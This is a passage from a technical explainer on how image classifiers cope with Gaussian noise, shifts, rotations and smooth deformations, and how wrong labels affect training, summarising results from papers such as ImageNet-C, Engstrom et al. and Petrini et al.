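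With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is 0.23, the same as in the linear example. More noise gives a larger radius only if p stays high enough. At σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.16 if p remains 0.99, but 0.13 if p drops to 0.6. In practice, f is therefore trained on noisy images.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a lower bound from samples, and the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level. If all of 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same answer, then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. This is the largest radius the method can certify with that many samples at that confidence level, and each image requires 100,000 runs of the network.

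The guarantee is that g's answer stays the same, whether or not that answer is correct. It doesn't apply to f, which may change its answer after a much smaller change to the image. It also covers only changes that are short in pixel distance. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge, 20 pixels tall, sideways by one pixel changes 20 values by 1, a length of 4.5, so a radius of 0.23 doesn't cover even this tiny warp. Typical noise at σ = 0.1 has a length of 5.54, which is also far outside the radius, although g uses that noise to compute its answer.

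### ImageNet-C and its 2019 results

Measuring distances to a boundary takes a separate search for every image, whereas measuring accuracy on noisy images takes only one run per image. For each corruption in ImageNet-C, the corruption error (CE) is a network's total error over the five severities divided by AlexNet's, usually given as a percentage. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average CE over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

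A network can lower its mCE by making fewer mistakes on all images, including clean ones. To separate this from robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error rate from its error rate on corrupted images before dividing. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 44% of clean images and 89% of noisy ones, while a newer network misclassifies 24% and 71%. The newer network has a corruption error of 71/89, or 80%, which looks like an improvement. But noise raises its error rate by 47 points and AlexNet's by only 45, so its relative corruption error is 47/45, or 104%.

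The results from 2019 were much like this. These are some of the networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, all trained on clean images only:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | CE for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 89 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 87 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 80 |

ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images but only 20% fewer on images with Gaussian noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that relative robustness had hardly changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

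Scores on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise can depend on whether the noise is added directly or the images come from the published files, which were lightly compressed as JPEGs. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network trained with Gaussian noise on the most severe level. It classified 57% of images correctly when they added the noise directly, but only 10% when they used the published files, though people can barely see the difference. An Inception v3 trained without noise lost much less, averaging 40.3% with directly added noise and 36.6% on the published files over the five severities. Testing only on the published files can therefore miss most of a network's improvement on pure Gaussian noise.

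Scores have improved since. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that ResNet-50 still has an mCE of 76.7 with its original training, but 66.5 with a modern recipe that uses stronger augmentation and optimisation. ConvNeXt-base, a newer design, reaches 53.6. Its clean error is 16.0%, against 24.3% for the original ResNet-50 in the same comparison. From the original ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-base, mCE fell by 30%, roughly in step with the 34% fall in clean error. ConvNeXt-base still makes more than half as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images.

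### Design choices that help against Gaussian noise

An mCE combines errors under noise with errors under fog, blur and other corruptions. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 pretrained networks on ImageNet with and without Gaussian noise. They ranked the networks by accuracy in each condition and called a network robust if it ranked higher with noise than without. Based on comparisons between networks that differed in one respect, they recommend large filters in the first layer, low input resolution, average pooling and, among vision transformers, ordinary supervised training over CLIP.

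A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers, so the patch size is the size of its first filter. Bigger filters can average out more noise. The average of k × k independent noise values has a standard deviation of σ/k, and Kim and colleagues prove a similar relation for any filter that suppresses fine detail strongly enough. Yet their results for one transformer, ViT-Base at a resolution of 224 × 224, don't show that bigger patches make it more accurate in noise:

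| Training data | Patch size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in noise | Points lost | Places gained in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16 | 79.2% | 62.2% | 16.9 | 375 |
| ImageNet | 32 | 74.9% | 58.4% | 16.5 | 506 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 8 | 85.8% | 73.5% | 12.3 | 27 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 16 | 84.5% | 71.2% | 13.3 | 65 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 32 | 80.7% | 65.3% | 15.4 | 327 |

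The networks with the largest patches gained the most places but had the lowest accuracy in noise among networks with the same training data. In the lower group, they also lost the most points. The change in rank partly reflects where a network started, because a network near the bottom of the clean ranking has more places to gain. Training data mattered more than patch size. With 16-pixel patches, pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset raised accuracy in noise by 9 points.

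A controlled experiment provides better evidence for larger filters. Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five smaller image collections and found that larger first-layer filters and lower resolutions both raised accuracy in noise. Lower resolution also helped many of the pretrained transformers in noise. In twelve pairs that differed only in resolution, the higher-resolution network was always more accurate on clean images, but the lower-resolution one was more accurate in noise in nine pairs. The difference was largest in the smallest network, ViT-Tiny, which scored 40.3% in noise at 224 × 224 and 30.5% at 384 × 384. In the largest transformers, it was under half a point. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which removes part of the noise before the image reaches the network.

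Pooling replaces a small window of values with one number. Over four equal values with independent noise, the average has half the standard deviation of a single value. The maximum is the value that the noise raised most, so it is about one standard deviation too high. Replacing maximum with average pooling in the first stage of ResNet-50 raised accuracy on noisy test images in all five collections. Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 43.1% on aircraft photographs, from 42.2% to 51.2% on cars, and from 26.1% to 26.8% on birds, though the gain on birds is smaller than the variation between training runs.

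### CLIP and DINOv2

CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions, and DINOv2 from images without labels. Both turn an image into a vector, called an embedding, that a simple classifier can use. In Kim and colleagues' ImageNet test, four versions of CLIP's ViT-Base that were trained further on ImageNet fell from 85–86% accuracy to 67–71% on noisy images. The best supervised network of the same design fell from 85.1% to 74.5%, but two other supervised networks fell to 61% and 62%, so supervised training doesn't reliably beat CLIP.

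Kim and colleagues trace much of CLIP's weakness to a preprocessing step that subtracts one constant from every pixel value and divides by another. CLIP divides by about 0.27, while many supervised transformers divide by 0.5, so the same noise is nearly twice as large when it reaches CLIP's first layer. The image's pixel values are also larger by the same factor, so the scaling alone doesn't prove that CLIP must be more sensitive. The experiment is more convincing. When the researchers trained CLIP networks further on photographs of cats and dogs, switching to the supervised constants raised accuracy on noisy images from 70.2% to 77.3% for OpenAI's original version, and from 54.0% to 75.6% for one trained on a different collection of captioned images. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly in both cases.

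Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, report much smaller losses from Gaussian noise. They averaged accuracy over a range of strengths meant to reflect ordinary image editing, so their noise was probably milder. On ImageNet, CLIP's ViT-L/14 fell from 68.4% to 66.0%, and DINOv2's larger ViT-g/14 from 86.6% to 85.7%. On Food101, a collection of food photographs, CLIP lost 5.4 points and DINOv2 lost 4.4. These figures aren't a fair comparison of the two models, because the CLIP classifier matched images to class names without labelled examples, while the DINOv2 classifier was a layer trained on labelled images.

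Liu and colleagues also compared the stability of networks of equal size. They measured the radius of the smallest ball containing the embeddings of differently damaged copies of an image, where a smaller radius means greater stability. Under Gaussian noise, DINOv2's ViT-L/14 had a smaller radius than CLIP's ViT-L/14 on all three image collections, although CLIP was more stable under some other corruptions, such as defocus blur. Transformers were more stable than ResNets of similar size. Larger DINOv2 networks were more stable than smaller ones, but the reverse was mostly true within CLIP.

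*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP with two other models that learn from captions, SigLIP and ALIGN, in six areas, including medical scans, traffic scenes and satellite images. A language model, GPT-4o, picked suitable corruptions for each area from a fixed list. CLIP was the most robust overall and ALIGN the least. In some areas, smaller patches and higher resolution helped, contrary to the advice of Kim and colleagues. Besides noise, the corruptions included changes in brightness and rotation, which averaging over larger patches wouldn't protect against.

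### Robustness early in training

A network's sensitivity to noise also depends on when its early layers stop learning. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) followed a ResNet-18 through training and compared each layer's outputs for clean and corrupted versions of the same images. In the first layers, the two outputs were most similar early in training and then diverged, especially under severe corruption. The later layers' outputs did not diverge in this way. The whole network didn't necessarily classify corrupted images better early in training, since its later layers still had much to learn.

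One experiment tested whether the early state was worth keeping by freezing the first layers at different points in training and retraining the rest. Disturbing the input raised the loss less when the first layers came from an early epoch than when they came from a late one. Two training methods build on this result. One stops updating the first layers after an early epoch. The other trains normally for a while, then resets the first layers to a saved early state and continues with very small updates to them. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C was 39.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 42.5% for the frozen version and 43.1% for the reset version. Combining the reset with a stronger training recipe gave 46.5%, but part of that gain may come from the recipe.

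In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang and colleagues measured the stability of each filter in a trained ResNet-18 by dividing the change in its output by the change in the image. Under Gaussian noise, the share of stable filters, those with a small ratio, was highest in the first layers and fell with depth. They then kept only the more stable half of the first layer's filters, set the others to zero and fitted a new output layer on clean images. Accuracy dropped less under corruption than when they kept the less stable half. Their training method keeps the most stable filters and replaces the rest with flipped or rearranged copies. It lowered the mCE of ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 72.4 and that of ConvNeXt-base from 53.6 to 50.7, while clean accuracy fell by about one point in each case. Like the ImageNet-C averages for freezing and resetting, these scores cover all 15 corruptions, so the gain against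 Gaussian noise alone may be larger or smaller.

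## Warps and a trained classifier

For Gaussian noise, an image's distance from a flat boundary determines the error rate. This isn't true for warps, because the direction in which a warp moves an image depends on the image's edges and strokes. Warps can also move an image very far in pixel distance, and even a shift that people barely notice may move it as far as heavy noise does.

### Small movements, large pixel distances

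A handwritten 1 can be approximated by a white bar, 3 pixels wide and 20 tall, on a black background. Moving the bar one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black on its left and 20 pixels white on its right. Each of these 40 pixels changes by 1, so the Euclidean distance between the two images is √40, or 6.3. A shift of 2 pixels gives a distance of 8.9, and any shift of 3 or more gives 11.0, because the old and new bars no longer overlap. Deleting the bar changes its 60 pixels, which gives a distance of 7.7. The original 1 is therefore closer in pixel distance to an empty black image than to a copy of itself shifted by 2 pixels.

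Typical Gaussian noise on a 28 × 28 image has a length of 28σ, so the 2-pixel shift is as long as noise with σ = 0.32. Soft edges reduce the distance between the original and shifted images. If brightness takes four pixels to rise from black to white, a one-pixel shift changes four values by 0.25 in each row instead of one value by 1, which halves the distance.

A rotation by θ moves a point at distance r from the centre by 2r sin(θ/2). At 15 degrees, a point 10 pixels from the centre moves 2.6 pixels, and at 30 degrees it moves 5.2. The ends of a digit's strokes can therefore move by more than a stroke's width, while the middle of the digit hardly moves.

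With a linear classifier, noise of length 8.9 typically moves an MNIST image only 0.32 towards or away from the boundary. A shift of the same length can move it by anything from 0 to 8.9. Suppose the classifier has positive weights where the bar of a 1 usually is and negative weights beside it. A 2-pixel shift then moves most of the bar onto negative weights, and the score drops sharply. If the weights vary slowly across the image, the same shift barely changes the score. Training can make a classifier much more or much less sensitive to warps than to noise of equal length.

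### Convolution and aliasing

Convolutional networks, such as AlexNet and the ResNets, seem well protected against shifts. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, such as a 3 × 3 grid of weights, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The results form another grid, called a feature map. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, so does the feature map. This property is called shift equivariance. Averaging the map over all positions then gives a number that doesn't depend on where the object is. A network that used only these two operations on an endless image would be shift-invariant, meaning it would give the same answer after any shift.

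Real networks also shrink their feature maps to save computation, often by keeping every second value. Suppose a filter responds to corners, and one row of its feature map is 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0. Keeping the first, third, fifth and seventh values gives 0 0 0 0, so the corner has disappeared. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the 1 moves to the fifth position and is kept.

Fine stripes cause a similar problem. The row 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 shrinks to 0 0 0 0, or to 1 1 1 1 after a one-pixel shift. This is called aliasing. Detail too fine for the remaining grid turns into a false coarse pattern, which changes with the exact position of the picture. Blurring before shrinking prevents it. Replacing each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour turns the stripes into 0.5 everywhere in both positions. The same blur turns the corner into 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, and the values that remain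 after shrinking add up to 0.5 before and after the shift.

ResNet-50 halves the width and height of its feature maps five times. Without such blurring, a shift is certain to move the final map without otherwise changing it only if it is a multiple of 32 pixels both horizontally and vertically. One in 1,024 whole-pixel shifts meets this condition.

In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) credit Azulay and Weiss (2018) and Zhang (2019) with tracing the shift sensitivity of convolutional networks to aliasing in both downsampling and nonlinear units. A unit that replaces negative values with 0 puts a sharp bend into a smooth signal. The bend contains fine detail, so aliasing can return even if an earlier layer has removed all fine detail.

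Image borders also break the symmetry. A filter at the edge of the image needs values from outside it, and most networks supply zeros. Responses near the edge then differ from those in the middle, and later layers can use the difference as information about position. A real shift also pushes part of the scene out of the frame and brings in new content on the other side.

If a network's design doesn't guarantee invariance, the network has to learn it from examples. Ordinary photographs show few unusual positions or angles, because photographers tend to put the subject near the middle and hold the camera level. Convolution doesn't guarantee invariance to rotation, since a filter that responds to vertical edges doesn't respond to the same edges after a quarter-turn.

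Vision transformers have different weaknesses. A shift by less than one patch changes the contents of every patch. Most transformers also add a positional encoding, a set of numbers that represents each patch's location. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this information remains in the output. They fitted a linear formula to predict a patch's location from its features, using microscope images of uniform materials, which have no sky or central subject to indicate location. For DINOv2, the formula explained about 80% or more of the variation in location. Some individual features depended almost entirely on position, whatever the image showed. Features from CLIP and from networks trained on class labels contained much less positional information. A classifier can ignore positional features, so their presence doesn't prove that a shift will change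 its prediction.

### Random and worst-case warps

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) measured how small shifts and rotations affect ordinary convolutional networks. The figures below come from a later revision. The tests allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image width, which meant 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. Black pixels filled the areas left empty.

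One test applied a single random warp to each image, another applied ten random warps, and a third applied a grid of 775 warps that combined 31 rotation angles with 5 horizontal and 5 vertical shifts. In the last two tests, an image counted as correct only if the network classified every warped copy correctly.

| Images | Clean accuracy | One random warp | Worst of 10 random warps | Worst of 775 warps |
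|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network was right on 61% of randomly warped images, but for 97% of the images at least one warp in the grid fooled it. The 61% figure is relevant to someone sorting carelessly scanned pictures, if the scanner's errors are spread over the same range. The 97% figure matters if an adversary can choose the warp, or if a single failure is unacceptable. It also depends on how many warps the researchers tried, because adding more to the grid can only raise it. The grid has gaps of 2 degrees between angles and, on ImageNet, 12 pixels between shifts, so the true worst-case failure rates may be higher.

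Failures are concentrated in certain images. If each random warp of an MNIST digit caused a failure independently with probability 5.8%, 55% of digits would have no failures in ten warps, but the measured figure is 73%. About 10% of the digits that the network classified correctly without a warp failed under at least a fifth of the warps in the grid.

Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did. On CIFAR-10, the classifier labeled 66% of images correctly under all 25 shifts without rotation, but only 25% under all 31 rotations without a shift. With one random warp per image, accuracy was 89% for shifts and 75% for rotations. This is consistent with the design of convolution, which partly handles shifts but does not handle rotations.

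Nearly all the warped digits still had enough information to identify their class. A network of the same design, trained on warped digits, classified 95.8% of the test digits correctly under all 775 warps. The ordinary network's 26% was therefore mostly due to the network, not to information lost in warping.

Cropping doesn't explain the failures either. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border around each picture, wide enough that no warp could cut anything off, and trained new networks on the bordered images. Accuracy on the grid was 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, compared with 31.4% on ImageNet without the border. The ImageNet result may be lower because the warps now moved and tilted the picture's edges, which had always been in the same place in training.

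How the software fills the gaps also affects accuracy. When the researchers trained a network with black fill and tested it with mirrored edges, or the reverse, accuracy fell significantly. Some errors on warped images may therefore be caused by an unfamiliar border rather than by the object's movement.

Adversarial training against small pixel changes didn't protect against warps. An MNIST network trained this way scored 88.0% on randomly warped digits and 1.2% on the grid, worse than the ordinary network on both. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the grid score from 2.8% to 6.0% but lowered accuracy on random warps from 60.9% to 58.3%. Since a one-pixel shift can change an edge pixel from black to white, most warps are far outside the limits used in this training.

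Engstrom and colleagues also tried a defence that resembles randomized smoothing, but takes the most common answer over random warps instead of random noise. For the ordinary ImageNet network, this raised accuracy on the grid from 31.4% to 40.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 76.0% to 73.2%. On MNIST, however, accuracy on the grid fell from 26.0% to 18.8%. If an adversary has turned an image by 30 degrees, the defence may turn it further, up to 45 degrees in total.

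### Why gradient search misses the worst warps

Searches that follow the gradient of the loss are usually good at finding changes to individual pixels that cause errors. They can also be applied to warps, because bilinear interpolation makes brightness change continuously with the angle and the shift. A program can therefore adjust the three numbers that define the warp in the direction that raises the loss. Engstrom and colleagues ran 200 such steps from a random start.

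The CIFAR-10 network classified 62.7% of images correctly after the gradient search, about the same as after one random warp. Trying ten random warps and keeping the worst lowered accuracy to 20.1%, and searching the full grid lowered it to 2.8%. On ImageNet, accuracy was 63.1% after the gradient search and 47.8% after the worst of ten random warps. Testing with gradient search alone would have greatly overstated how robust these networks were.

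When the researchers plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A search that climbs one of these peaks stops there, even if a much higher one lies a few degrees away. MNIST had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives little guidance. For many images, the angles at which the network misclassified them were scattered across the range, between angles at which it was correct.

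Having so few parameters makes the problem worse. In a search over thousands of pixel values, a point that is a peak in some directions usually still has a way up in others. A search over only three numbers has few other directions to try, so it gets stuck more easily. But having so few parameters also makes a grid search practical. Ten values for each of three numbers give 1,000 combinations, while ten values for each of 784 pixels would give 10⁷⁸⁴.

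### Shift tests on a recent transformer

Vision transformers have replaced convolutional networks in many systems, but shifting an image can still change their predictions. Michaeli and Soudry started from XCiT, a transformer that turns 224 × 224 images into a set of feature maps. A standard transformer compares patches with one another, but XCiT compares whole maps by multiplying two maps position by position and adding up the products. If both maps shift together, the sum stays the same. XCiT uses these sums as weights for mixing the maps, so the mixed maps shift with the image.

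Other parts of XCiT are sensitive to shifts, so the researchers replaced them. Their version removes fine detail before lowering the resolution. It also enlarges the maps before each nonlinear unit and shrinks them afterwards, so that the detail the unit adds doesn't cause aliasing. It has no positional encoding, and its filters treat opposite edges of the image as neighbours.

The main tests used cyclic shifts, in which whatever leaves one side of the image reappears on the other. The table gives ImageNet results for XCiT-Small, the larger of two sizes. "Unchanged" is the share of images whose prediction stayed the same after one random shift. The last two columns count an image as correct only if the network was right for all 169 shifts in a grid, with shifts of up to 6 pixels in whole-pixel steps or up to 3 pixels in half-pixel steps.

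| Version | Clean accuracy | Unchanged, whole-pixel shift | Unchanged, half-pixel shift | Worst case, whole-pixel grid | Worst case, half-pixel grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The ordinary version lost 11 points in the worst case to shifts of at most 6 pixels, less than 3% of the image width. Adaptive sampling, an older method, chooses which values to keep when shrinking a map based on the picture's content. It protects completely against whole-pixel shifts but much less against half-pixel ones.

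Sensitivity also depends on the task. After further training on CIFAR-10, the ordinary XCiT-Small kept 98.4% of its predictions under whole-pixel shifts. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, it kept only 87.4%. With more classes, more images probably lie close to a boundary between them.

Cyclic shifts don't occur in real photographs, so Michaeli and Soudry ran two more realistic tests. In one, they cut a 224 × 224 window out of a larger image and moved it by up to 6 pixels, so that content left and entered the frame as it does when a camera moves. In the other, they used bilinear interpolation to shift the image by fractions of a pixel. In both tests, the alias-free network had higher worst-case accuracy than the ordinary and adaptive versions and three other transformer designs. A plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy when the window moved, but under fractional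 shifts it did better than the ordinary XCiT and two designs that borrow features from convolutional networks. So a network's ranking on one kind of shift doesn't predict its ranking on another.

Training the alias-free XCiT-Small took 487 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 69 for the ordinary version. The researchers also replaced the nonlinear units of the smaller network with polynomials, which in theory removes the remaining aliasing and makes the invariance exact. This raised the share of unchanged predictions from 98.8% to 99.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%.

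### Classifying a rotated image and recognising the rotation

In *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations*, Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026) trained small vision transformers only on upright images and tested them on rotated ones. They compared a standard learned positional encoding, which stores a set of numbers for each place in the image, with one derived from the similarities between patches.

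| Test images | Rotation | Standard encoding | Similarity-based encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-drawn digits | 15° | 66.3% | 86.2% |
| Computer-drawn digits | 30° | 34.4% | 56.9% |
| Computer-drawn digits | 90° | 3.0% | 18.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5° | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15° | 58.2% | 64.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30° | 32.8% | 23.8% |

The similarity-based encoding helped at small angles but not always at large ones. At 90 degrees, the standard network got 3% of the digits right, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The rotated digits must have resembled other digits to the network, so its errors were systematic. These networks were small and never saw a rotated image in training, so their scores don't indicate how large pretrained models would do.

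*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tests larger models on two abilities that make conflicting demands. A model can discard orientation when it classifies a rotated photograph of a dog, but to recognise that one photograph is a rotated copy of another, it has to keep information about orientation or compare the shapes directly. The paper first examines vision encoders, the parts of such models that turn an image into an embedding, by comparing the embeddings of upright and rotated letters and other written characters. The embeddings stayed similar up to about 30 degrees of rotation and then grew less alike, most of all for DINOv2. Those from SigLIP and the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles images and text, changed less.

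A larger change in the embedding may encode the angle and still leave the class easy to read, so it isn't necessarily a defect. A small change doesn't prove that the encoder recognises the rotated character, because two different characters may also have similar embeddings.

The researchers then tested six models from 2025 on pairs of pictures. The second picture was either the first rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or a rotated version of a different picture. In one prompt, the researchers asked the models to choose the main object from seven options. In another, they asked whether rotating the first picture could produce the second. A model that always answered "no" to the second question would be right half the time.

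| Model | Photographs, object named | Photographs, rotation recognised | Sketches, object named | Sketches, rotation recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100% | 59.4% | 94.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 77.7% | 96.5% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 50.3% | 96.5% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 64.6% | 96.0% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 92.7% | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 99.5% | 94.5% | 92.3% |

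Most of the models named the object almost perfectly but often missed the rotation. Nearly all of their errors were "no" answers that should have been "yes". Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, accepted only 0.5% of the genuine rotations among photographs. GPT-5.2 was the exception and scored similarly on both tasks. Its advantage shrank on written characters turned by 10 to 90 degrees, where it scored 75.6% on a collection of 50 scripts and 67.8% on handwritten English letters.

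The test is weaker evidence that the models can classify rotated images. The prompt that asked the models to identify the object included both pictures, and the first was upright, so a model could have answered correctly without recognising anything in the rotated one. The low scores for recognising rotation may also partly reflect how the models interpreted the question. When first given one correct and one incorrect example, GPT-5.2 accepted 85% of rotated Malayalam characters, up from 34%, while its correct rejections of different characters fell only from 94% to 91%.

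### Warps and noise of equal pixel size

None of these experiments compares a warp with noise of the same length. *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (Petrini, Favero and colleagues, 2021) makes that comparison, using small, smooth random deformations instead of rotations and shifts. Such a deformation stretches some parts of the picture and squeezes others, as if the picture were printed on a rubber sheet with its edges fixed to a frame. Because the edges stay in place, no part of the picture leaves the image and there are no gaps to fill.

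To generate one, a program gives every point a horizontal and a vertical displacement. If s and t are a point's horizontal and vertical coordinates, running from 0 to 1 across the image, its horizontal displacement is

Σ C_ij sin(iπs) sin(jπt),

where i and j are whole numbers from 1 upwards. The vertical displacement has the same form, with its own coefficients. Every sine is zero at the edges, so the frame stays in place. Each coefficient C_ij comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance T/(i² + j²), so slow waves tend to be stronger than fast ones. T sets the strength of the deformation, and a cutoff c excludes waves with i² + j² > c². At c = 3, only four waves remain in each direction, which gives broad, gentle bulges. If T is too large, the sheet folds over itself and shapes break apart. The main measurements use deformations that typically move a point by about one pixel.

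Let f(x) be the network's output for an image x, and τx the deformed image. The relative stability R_f is

R_f = median of ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / median of ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²,

where η is random noise whose length equals the average length of τx − x. If R_f is 1, deformation and noise of equal size change the output equally. If it is 0.01, deformation changes the output only a tenth as much as noise does, because the formula squares the changes. R_f doesn't count errors, since an output can change a lot without crossing a boundary.

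For a linear classifier that computes one score from d pixel values, the change τx − x has a ratio of d cos²α, where α is the angle between the change and the weight vector. The ratio is about 1 for a change in a random direction, 0 for a change along the decision boundary, and d for a change perpendicular to the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072.

Before training, R_f was close to 1 for every network and image dataset that Petrini and colleagues measured. Convolution alone therefore doesn't make a network more tolerant of smooth deformation than of noise. After training, R_f was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 for ResNets and EfficientNets (a more recent convolutional design) on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The networks were trained with the usual random shifts, crops and flips, but leaving these out made only a small difference. On CIFAR-10, R_f began to fall once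 the training set contained about 1,000 images and kept falling as the set grew.

Two older designs behaved differently. In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer has a separate weight for each pixel, so nothing the network learns in one part of the image carries over to another. Petrini and colleagues trained one with four hidden layers of 64 units, and its R_f rose above 1 during training, meaning it became more sensitive to smooth deformation than to random noise of equal length. The R_f of LeNet, an early convolutional network, stayed above 1 on most of the image collections and fell only to about 0.6 on CIFAR-10.

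The researchers then trained 15 architectures on CIFAR-10 and compared R_f with the error rate on ordinary test images. The correlation between the logarithms of the two was 0.97, and the relation was approximately

test error ≈ 0.2 √R_f.

At R_f = 0.04, for example, deformation changes the output √0.04 = 0.2 times as much as noise does, and the predicted error rate is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%. The prediction is 2% at R_f = 0.01 and 20% at R_f = 1. Reducing R_f to a quarter of its value halves the predicted error. The factor of 0.2 was fitted to CIFAR-10 and may differ for other images.

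A low R_f can result from less sensitivity to deformation or from more sensitivity to noise. To separate the two, Petrini and colleagues divided each change in the output by the typical difference between outputs for two unrelated test images. For both modern networks they tested on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, sensitivity to noise increased with more training data, while sensitivity to deformation rose in some cases and fell in others. The ratio of the two sensitivities predicted the error rate much better than either did alone. A network with a low R_f may therefore still be very sensitive to noise, so R_f can't replace a test on noisy images.

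Petrini and colleagues explain the growing sensitivity to noise with a simplified example in which only one direction in the space of images affects the class. Suppose two training images from different classes are 0.2 apart in that direction and 5 apart in the others. A network that uses all directions can change its output gradually over the whole distance. A network that uses only the relevant direction has to make the same change within 0.2, so its output is 25 times steeper there. Noise in that direction then changes the output more, but the network has based its boundary on the feature that determines the class.

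### Stability and accuracy

The correlation of 0.97 doesn't show that stability to deformation causes accuracy. The 15 architectures differ in depth, size and many other ways, any of which could affect R_f and the error rate separately. Accuracy may also lead to stability, if learning to recognise objects well makes a network ignore small changes of shape. An EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet had a lower R_f and a lower error on CIFAR-10 than one trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but the pretraining could have improved many other things too.

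Petrini's doctoral thesis, *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), reports that fully connected networks can learn to ignore irrelevant straight-line directions in the space of images but may do poorly at learning to ignore rotations and smooth deformations. In those cases, a kernel method, which compares images by a fixed measure of similarity instead of learning its own features, may do better. Convolutional networks are much better suited to learning to ignore such changes. The thesis again finds that networks with greater invariance to deformation tend to be more accurate, but this is still a correlation.

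Testing whether stability improves accuracy would require changing a network's stability and nothing else. The alias-free transformer comes close to this for shifts. It kept 99.5% of its predictions under shifts, against 91.4% for the ordinary version, but its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 81.8% against 82.0%. On CIFAR-100, it scored 85.8% against 85.6% after pretraining on ImageNet, but 83.4% against 85.3% when trained from scratch. Greater stability to shifts didn't reliably improve accuracy on unshifted images. Stability to smooth deformations could have a different effect, because these deformations resemble the natural differences in shape between one cat and another, or one handwritten 7 and another.

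## What wrong labels do to training

Label noise changes a classifier's weights, unlike noise and warps at test time. If the training set labels a 7 as a 1, every training step on that image raises the score for 1 and lowers the score for 7, even though the image is clear. The damage depends on whether the correct labels on other 7s outweigh the false one, and on whether the network learns to treat this 7 as an exception.

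### The average training step

Write a label as a list of K numbers, with 1 for the recorded class and 0 for every other class. Under symmetric label noise, the average of this list over many random draws has 1 − η in the true class's place and η/(K − 1) in each other place. With λ = ηK/(K − 1), the same average is

(1 − λ) × true label + λ/K for every class.

Here λ is the share of labels that must be redrawn for a share η of all labels to be wrong. For ten classes and η = 0.4, λ is 0.444. The true class then gets 0.556 + 0.044 = 0.6, and each other class gets 0.044.

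The derivative of cross-entropy is the network's probability minus the label's entry, so averaging over the noise replaces the recorded label with the average label. Label smoothing, a common technique that spreads a share λ of every correct label evenly over all classes, trains on this same average label. Symmetric label noise and label smoothing therefore have the same average gradient at any given setting of the weights.

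If y_k is the true label's entry for class k, the average derivative splits into two parts:

(1 − λ)(p_k − y_k) + λ(p_k − 1/K).

The first part is the ordinary clean derivative, shrunk by the factor 1 − λ, and it carries the training signal. The second part pulls all the probabilities towards 1/K. It is zero for an untrained network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. For this network, clean labels give a derivative of −0.9 for the true class and 0.1 for each other class. With η = 0.4, the average derivatives are −0.5 and 0.056, so the average step points in the same direction and is 56% as long.

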